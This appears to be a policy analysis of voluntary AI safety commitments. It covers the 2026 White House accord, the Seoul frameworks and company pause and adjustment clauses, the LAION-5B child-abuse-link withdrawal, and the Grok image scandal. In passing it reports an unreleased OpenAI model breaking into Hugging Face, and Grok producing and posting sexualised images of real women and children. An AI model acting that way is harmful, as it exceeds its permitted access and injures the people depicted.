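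The accord itself had no deadlines. Those came on 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit.

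Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any standards for the auditor to apply. Each company also sets its own standards, although the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared ones. A company with weak standards could pass its audit more easily than one with strict standards, and both could advertise that they had passed.

### Compared with the pledge of 2023

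Like the 2023 pledge, the new accord has no punishment for companies that don't follow through, but it is firmer in other respects.

| | Pledge of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Verification | No system for checking; academics later scored public documents | An outside auditor that each company hires |
| What the public sees | A report on each significant new model | No date or stated duty to publish an audit |
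| Dates | No deadlines for the companies' safety work | Two deadlines, four and a half weeks apart |
| Named penalty or enforcer | None | None |
| Relation to law | In force until regulation covers the same issues | May eventually make sense to turn into law |

An auditor with access to a company's systems could discover what Wang and colleagues couldn't learn from public documents, such as how well the company protects its model weights and how long it spends on red-teaming.

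Whether anyone else will benefit depends on what happens to the findings. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. This has some value because directors can overrule a chief executive, but customers and rivals may never learn that a company did badly. Even if an audit raised the chance of detection from 10% to 90%, it would deter nobody without a penalty.

Audits could still help if the companies are in something like a Stag Hunt, where each will keep testing at length only if it trusts its rivals to do the same. Clean reports from trusted auditors could create that trust, but only if companies can see their rivals' reports. Publishing even a short verdict for each company would build more confidence than another signing ceremony. Written audits might also make the accord partly enforceable in court, if people harmed by a model could show that the company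 knew about a weakness and didn't fix it. None of the accord's deadlines had arrived when the White House announced them, so for now the accord has tightened only the written norms.

### Accepting responsibility or policing themselves

David Sacks, by then advising Trump on AI, said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership. There is a reasonable case for this view. The developers know their systems best, and their senior executives signed a document that makes their boards responsible for oversight. The accord also took effect without the months or years that legislation can take. The vice president also praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

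Basu summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Critics had said much the same about the June order. Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed Trump's acknowledgement that AI was a threat but said the voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Steinhauser expected the companies to keep cutting corners on safety.

The critics' description is hard to dispute, because Trump gave the same one. He told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", that AI companies should police themselves, and that there had been "tremendous self-policing". The disagreement is about whether self-policing is enough, and the summer's events suggest that it is not. OpenAI had internal controls and warnings before July, but they did not prevent the break-in. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, signed the accord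 but called it only "a start".

### The bills in Congress

The accord's reference to later law may give companies a reason to comply, but only if they believe that Congress might act. In mid-September senators were debating a "duty of care", under which the Commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

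By the morning of the accord, the talks had stalled. Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement. Later that day, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Warner's office said Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

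Warner had also introduced a bill that would make government access compulsory. Under the Secure A.I. Development Act, developers would have to give the NSA a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, or at least $36.5 million over a full year, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). That may not deter a company like Anthropic, whose leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The law firm King & Spalding observed in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* that the bill wouldn't make developers wait for the NSA to finish testing before releasing a model.

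Three stronger proposals were before Congress by 4 December: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, as it would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Unlike the September Senate draft, none of the three would override stronger state laws.

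## The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

The 2023 White House pledge left each company free to decide what to do if its tests found something alarming. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to decide this in advance and publish their decisions in safety frameworks. Each framework would state which dangers the company tests for, which results it would treat as intolerable, and what it would do if a model produced them. The companies had to publish them by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

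Nine of the sixteen signatories had already signed the White House pledge. The other seven were xAI, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The UK government last added signatories to its web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

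### A promise to stop

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA has archived in full, repeats much of the White House pledge, including red-teaming and public reports on models.

The new commitments covered what a company would do after testing a model. It would assess the model's risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them and give examples. It would also describe the safeguards for keeping risk below those thresholds. If no safeguards could do that, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

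However, each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. A company that set its thresholds high enough would never have to stop. The signatories could also change their approach if they published their reasons, and the text included no penalty for breaking the promise or missing the deadline.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

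The AI evaluator METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. By March 2025, nine more companies had published one (METR, 2025). This is the best evidence that the Seoul pledge changed what companies did, because nine companies are unlikely to have written such unusual documents within seven months by coincidence, and the pledge's deadline fell near the end of that period.

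The undated index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows who delivered.

| | Original sixteen | Later four |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

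IBM only summarised the governance practices it already had, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. On 19 February 2025, about a week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025) announced that the companies had fallen short of their promises. Those that were behind did not catch up that year, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still put the total at twelve in December. Legal requirements have begun to appear since then, so a higher total today wouldn't necessarily be a result of the Seoul commitments.

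### What the frameworks contain

For its December comparison, METR looked for nine elements in each framework:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- tests that bring out a model's full abilities
- a schedule for testing
- accountability
- a process for updating the framework

Adding up METR's findings for each company gives the following totals.

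| Company | Elements present | Elements missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment, full-ability tests |
| xAI | 6 | Halting development, full-ability tests, schedule |
| Naver | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, full-ability tests |
| Nvidia | 5 | Thresholds, halting deployment, full-ability tests, schedule |
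| Cohere | 4 | Thresholds, both kinds of halting, full-ability tests, schedule |

The Seoul promise covered both developing and deploying a model, but only six of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting both. This means that only six of the twenty signatories had published such conditions, and one of them, Anthropic, changed its conditions two months later.

METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a vague sentence could count as much as a precise rule. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) graded the content against risk management principles from safety-critical industries, and the scores were far lower. The median framework scored about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice already used by its peers would score 51%.

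The 51% figure weakens the excuse that competition prevents companies from adopting better frameworks, because at least one competitor had already adopted each of those practices. A company might still struggle to adopt them all at once, but some gaps take little effort to close. Writing down a precise threshold, for example, takes no time away from training a model.

Companies' accounts of their own progress are unreliable. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, relied on xAI's own survey response when it listed xAI's framework as published and substantially implemented in its status table, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). The table gave Anthropic the same status and listed OpenAI as still implementing its framework. The institute couldn't tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got.

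Eight months later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and China's DeepSeek. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, and Mistral signed but had not delivered a framework by METR's count. The index covers six areas of safety, so xAI could in theory have followed its framework and still failed, which would mean the framework required very little.

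Even a complete framework may not guarantee that a company mitigates any risk. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion about OpenAI's framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, after sorting what the framework allows, refuses, demands, encourages and discourages. One reason to take their conclusion seriously is that OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards, but it only makes recommendations.

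### How an adjustment clause works

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. The framework also includes a five-step adjustment clause under the heading "Marginal risk".

1. Another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards.
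2. OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened.
3. OpenAI concludes that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
5. OpenAI keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires, but only in the area of ability concerned.

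Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival later fell to 30%, OpenAI could drop to 40%. Each time, OpenAI would have to find that the overall risk had barely changed, but it would make that judgment itself. If the rival then improved to 90%, OpenAI would have to go back above 90% to stay more protective. Under the clause, OpenAI's minimum therefore rises and falls with the rival's level, and its safeguards could stay low for as long as the rival's did.

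Rivals' carelessness can also influence OpenAI's decisions even if the company doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes rivals' models and their known safeguards. OpenAI doesn't have to announce that this factor changed the outcome.

Meta's framework has no such step in the passages that METR quotes, but it may not need one. Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. On a natural reading, if a rival's model already gives the same help, Meta's model doesn't reach the threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this problem for biological and chemical weapons by using baselines that a rival's careless release can't change. OpenAI's High threshold compares a model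 with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI.

### If a rival ships anyway

The case for adjustment clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals go ahead. Someone who wants help with a weapon will presumably use whichever model provides it, so a strict filter at OpenAI may prevent few attacks if an equally capable model has none. Pausing could even do harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

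An adjustment clause might also deter rivals from cutting corners, because a firm can't keep its advantage for long if others follow. But this works only on a rival that thinks ahead and has something to lose. If a newcomer would have cut its testing anyway, the clause only allows other firms to do the same.

That permission is the main argument against the clauses. The day after OpenAI published its clause, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line "we may adjust our requirements". The next sentence of OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for any adjustment. Such conditions matter, but each company's conditions restrain only that company.

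If three careful companies have the same clause and a fourth releases a poorly protected model, each of the three could conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk, since the dangerous help is already available. Each might be right, but all four would then have loose safeguards. The clauses would require the three to stay ahead of the fourth if it improved, but would give it no reason to improve. Regulators could also no longer point to a careful company as proof that better safeguards are affordable.

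The calculation in step three is also easy to get wrong, because a popular product that is easy to use could reach many more would-be attackers than an obscure one with the same abilities.

Rivals' behaviour is a stronger justification for relaxing a commitment to pause than for relaxing safeguards. A company that stops training could lose its whole lead, while one that keeps a filter on biological weapons mostly loses customers it shouldn't want and inconveniences some biologists. OpenAI's clause covers safeguards, where the justification is weaker, while Anthropic's 2026 change was about pausing.

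### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous ability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quoted Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures.

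Anthropic kept the pause in its next versions but relaxed some of the rules around it. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval encouraged rushed testing. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its version history that it had finished the latest set three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was building models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its security standard for models at the third level need not withstand any sophisticated insiders, whereas it had previously excluded only those working for a state.

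These were arguably adjustments by people learning to run a new system. Version 3.0 (24 February 2026) was different because it removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

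The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, dates from July 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It also concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic loosened its policy because it expected rivals to take advantage of a pause, before any had done so.

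Anthropic replaced the old promise with three commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay until it can.
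- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. They also don't cover the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases its commitments don't cover. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best, though it would have had that freedom without a policy.

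The new policy is stricter about disclosure. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model's contribution is small relative to that of rivals' models. If that comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The commitment to match better safeguards is also useful because it works like an adjustment clause that tightens requirements.

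But the policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. The promise not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold didn't depend on what anyone else did. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can now approve a model with serious remaining risks if they believe its benefits justify those risks. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach and explain why, as Anthropic did. That is a fair reading, and it means a signatory could give up almost any part of the promise by publishing a good explanation.

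The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some of them no longer trusted any AI company's safety promises, and asked why other companies should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't. This loss of trust does practical as well as moral harm if the companies are in a Stag Hunt, where each benefits from cooperating only if the others do too, because Anthropic had been among the most trusted.

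### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Astra

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish its model card, a short document on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety beforehand. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

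Google could argue that the Seoul text set a deadline for publishing frameworks but none for reporting on a particular model. Still, people were using Gemini 2.5 Pro during those three weeks without a report to help them decide whether they should. If a company can postpone its report by calling a widely available model experimental, its rivals have a reason to do the same. The dispute was about documentation and doesn't show that Google tested the model badly.

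In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Its framework required it to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and put its largest frontier training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for the model's release.

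While racing its rivals, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks after a model approached a threshold in the company's own framework. The White House pledge can't be shown to have achieved as much. But one of OpenAI's unreleased models had just broken into Hugging Face, so the company might have paused even without a framework. The pause was also less than a halt to development, although it may have been enough if OpenAI had specified the necessary safeguards by the time it ended.

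OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced the rewrite when Astra might already have reached that level. There may be good technical reasons for new rules, but outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether OpenAI is changing a threshold because it was flawed or because it was inconvenient.

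OpenAI now wants outside help with restraint. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the leading developers and government measures that change their incentives, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

### From a pledge to a legal duty

The Seoul pledge turned safety frameworks from a rare type of document into a common one, which lawmakers could then build on. But it didn't raise the minimum standard for companies. Six signatories published no framework and faced no visible penalty, and the company with the best-known promise to pause withdrew that promise.

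California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and signatories to the EU's code of practice must define measurable tiers of risk. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for both sets of rules and for New York's RAISE Act. The Seoul commitments were only partly responsible for that foundation, because the first frameworks came earlier. But it is easier to require a framework once a dozen companies have written one, since nobody can plausibly claim that writing one is impossible.

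Companies have since begun to write separate documents on how they comply with the law. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets Californian and European requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Under the new framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. This improves on the adjustment clause because it makes no exception for cases where rivals are careless, though OpenAI still decides what risk is acceptable.

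Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. This separation benefits companies because they can promise more in a voluntary framework than the law requires without necessarily making the extra promises enforceable. OpenAI's explicit instruction to "halt further development" is in its Preparedness Framework, which the company is now rewriting.

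## The withdrawal of LAION-5B over child abuse material

On 19 December 2023 the non-profit LAION took its best-known dataset, LAION-5B, off the internet after a study by a Stanford University researcher found links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in it. Possessing such material is a crime in most countries. LAION learned of the study from the press and withdrew the dataset within about a day. It had not signed the White House pledge, and the Seoul summit was still five months away, so neither prompted the withdrawal.

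### Billions of links

LAION-5B was a list of 5.85 billion links to images, each with a caption. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as they describe in *LAION-5B* (2022). They took each image's address and its alt text, the description a web page gives for people who can't see the image. Software then scored how well the text matched the image, and they discarded about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. The dataset contained no images, so anyone training a model on it first had to download them from the original websites.

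Companies such as OpenAI and Google already had huge collections of captioned images but kept them private. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, wanted to stop a few powerful companies from controlling AI. LAION therefore gave its dataset away.

Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using LAION-5B only for academic research, but this evidently did little to limit its use. Their own paper listed Stable Diffusion among the dataset's uses, and Stability AI had helped pay for the dataset, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Google had been more careful with its image generator, Imagen, which it withheld after an audit of the LAION data used to train it found pornography, racist slurs and harmful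 stereotypes.

### What LAION had checked

LAION knew that Common Crawl might contain illegal images and tried to filter them out. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes the filters for an earlier dataset, and LAION later cited this description when defending LAION-5B. Software estimated whether each image was sexual, and LAION dropped images that might be sexual if the caption or the picture also seemed to involve children.

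These filters depended on the software recognising sexual images. In a sample of 3,456 images that LAION checked by hand, the software correctly flagged four and missed eight. LAION built a new classifier for LAION-5B, but Schuhmann and colleagues still warned that harmful images were likely to get through.

The published descriptions don't mention any comparison with the lists of known abuse images that child protection organisations keep. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford study, considered this the main missed opportunity. In the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), he said that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had consulted such an organisation.

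LAION's staff knew the dataset might contain illegal images. "There's no guarantee all of them are out," its lead engineer wrote in an online chat, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*. Developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), but the dataset stayed up for another eight months.

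### The Stanford study

Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies the misuse of technology. He started work around September 2023, after an outsider who suspected a problem with the dataset had failed to get anyone to act. The outsider's examples did not match any known abuse images, so Thiel searched the parts of the dataset most likely to contain them.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) relied mainly on comparing images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The researchers didn't view any abuse content. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the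 matches where possible. Thiel's study found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them.

The true number was almost certainly higher. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, and he expected websites to take down abuse images faster than other content. If the dead links had led to abuse images only as often as the live ones, the count would rise from 1,008 to 1,440. Developers who downloaded the pictures in 2022 would have received many that were gone by the time Thiel looked. He also checked only a fraction of the dataset, and fingerprints can't identify an abuse image that nobody has reported. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the total could be two to five times what he had found.

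### Eight months of cleaning

LAION expected to put the dataset back online in the second half of January 2024, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators*. It did not release the new version, Re-LAION-5B, until 30 August. This version has about 5.5 billion pairs, and researchers must state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading it.

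LAION (2024) describes the revision in detail. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, together supplied about 16.2 million fingerprints, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared these with fingerprints it already had for the images in LAION-5B, so its staff never had to open a suspicious link. It removed 2,236 links, about one in every 2.6 million.

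Thiel had pointed out in December that publishing a cleaned dataset could expose the illegal links. If only those links were missing, anyone could compare the old and new versions to produce a directory of abuse images. LAION therefore also removed a much larger number of ordinary links. People with old copies can now delete everything missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal.

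The figure of 2,236 links covers only images that LAION's partners already knew about, so it can't set an upper limit on the abuse images in the whole dataset. LAION therefore goes too far when it calls the figure a "strict upper bound" and says it refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of links to abuse images. The figure may well overstate how many links still worked in 2024, because many of them were probably dead.

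LAION also complained that Stanford had told journalists before telling LAION, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. This is a fair objection, because security researchers normally warn an organisation privately so that it can fix a flaw before the public hears about it. An earlier warning might have brought the dataset down sooner. But at least one private warning had already failed, and publicity got the dataset taken down within a day.

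### Copies and models

Withdrawing LAION-5B stopped new downloads from LAION's site and Hugging Face, but it could not remove the copies people already had. LAION asked those people to delete or clean their copies, and in August 2024 it was still urging laboratories that used the old version to replace it. No central body hosts the downloaded images, so nobody can tell how many people complied.

Thiel thought the models caused most of the harm, and in late December 2023 he knew of no platform that had removed one. By then, developers had probably built thousands of models on an early, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion. "We can't take that back," said Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, noting that many people had the model on their own computers. Stability AI said it hosted only filtered versions and had not released the early one.

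That version stayed on Hugging Face until the New York company Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, the day before Re-LAION-5B came out. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer actively maintained. But David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company days earlier why the model was still available, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The timing suggests that Harris's question at least hurried the decision.

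Thiel praised LAION's improvements and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery. LAION said much less about models in its announcement. It argued that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them, and that a small non-profit can't clean up the whole web.

Even a complete recall might have achieved less than expected. Thiel's study cautioned that a model can combine what it has learned about children and about sex, so abuse images in the training data don't necessarily change its output drastically, though they probably have some influence. CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* reports that even removing all images of children from the training data offers only limited protection.

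### Why LAION acted within a day

The most convincing explanation for the withdrawal is the existing criminal law on possession. Others, including Google in an audit, had already found disturbing material in LAION's data. *From Pixels to Prose* (Singla, Yue and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found hateful content in the English part of LAION-5B. LAION's policy was to label offensive material and let users decide whether to include it. It couldn't treat abuse images that way, because a user who downloaded them could be committing a crime.

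The slower removal of the old Stable Diffusion model also fits this explanation. Stanford criticised the dataset and the model in the same report. The dataset came down at once because it linked to illegal images, but the model was not an illegal image and stayed up for eight more months. In Britain, even models that offenders had adapted to produce abuse images were still legal in May 2026, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

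The legal threat was not entirely clear, however. LAION distributed links, not images, and Thiel said nobody was quite sure how the law applied to someone with a thousand illegal images among billions. The only legal duty LAION (2023) mentioned in its withdrawal statement came from data protection law, after a discussion with the regulator in Hamburg. Disgust must also have mattered, since no organisation wants its name linked to child abuse. But disgust and the law both predated the study, and neither had prompted a withdrawal while the evidence was anecdotal.

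The penalty for possession was severe, but the chance of getting caught had been close to zero, partly because the law also bars people from searching for abuse images, which gave other researchers good reason not to investigate. Thiel could investigate because he had access to a fingerprinting service and worked with partners who were permitted to view the results. Once he had published, the withdrawal required no new legislation or company pledges.

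### Whether other developers followed

The withdrawal affected how some later datasets were made. Singla and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, cited the LAION case when they released a set of 16 million captioned images in June 2024. They ran the images from their least curated source through the same fingerprinting service that Thiel had used and removed 92 matches, which they thought were probably false alarms. Their other two sources had already been through similar checks. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models*, from July 2025, based its 19 million captions on the cleaned Re-LAION-5B.

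Commercial developers' practices are harder to see than those of researchers who publish their data. Thiel scanned only LAION's dataset, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that other public collections may have the same problem. Thiel expected closed models to have it too, to varying degrees. He could study LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and he noticed that developers of newer models were disclosing less about their training data. A company that wants to avoid LAION's embarrassment can clean its data or keep it secret, and keeping it secret takes less work.

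In April 2024 Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and other AI companies signed child-safety principles drawn up by the child protection group Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. The companies promised, among other things, to keep abuse material out of their training data. Singla and colleagues cited Thorn's guidance two months later, so it reached some people who build datasets. But the principles are no better as evidence about the signatories than the White House pledge, because most of the training data is secret.

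Thorn also wanted the sites that distribute models to act. In its analysis for the Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, it says that hosting sites, as well as developers, can reduce the risk by removing models. Hosts would then be a second safeguard when developers don't act, although the old Stable Diffusion model shows that a host may leave a model up for a long time when the law doesn't require its removal.

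### Permission to test

A developer can compare its training data with fingerprints of known abuse images without looking at anything illegal. Testing a finished model is harder, because a successful attempt to make it produce an abuse image creates one. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), the Home Office minister explained that British law therefore blocked companies from running such tests or exposed them to serious legal risk. The law that had forced LAION to act also made it difficult for more careful companies to find out when their safeguards failed.

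Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* begins to fix this. It lets ministers create a legal defence for people they authorise to test whether a model can produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who haven't consented. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge a fee for it or withdraw it. The testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, and they could examine a model before its release. The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but nobody can use the defence until ministers make the detailed regulations.

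The defence doesn't require testing, so a developer can still release an image generator without applying for authorisation. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further. But the defence removes a respectable excuse for not testing, which would make a later requirement easier to impose.

The Act also makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce child abuse images. A site that unknowingly hosts such a model avoids liability if it removes the model promptly after finding out. This would give hosts the same reason to act quickly that LAION had in 2023. But the offence didn't come into force when the Act passed, and the government says it is aimed at offenders who adapt models, not at AI developers. A general-purpose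 model with weak filters, like the one Runway left online until August 2024, would probably fall outside it.

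## Limits on sexualised images of real people after the Grok scandal

From 29 December 2025, X users could ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to undress women and children or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. When nine Reuters reporters gave identical or nearly identical prompts to Grok's main rivals, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three declined every time, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*.

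Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimated that 41% of these, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, included sexualised images of men and children and estimated a total of just over three million in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The figure for children comes from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

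xAI had something to gain from loose filters. It had marketed a "spicy mode" for explicit content, and X's head of product said on 6 January that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in X's history, though he didn't mention the images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites reporting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

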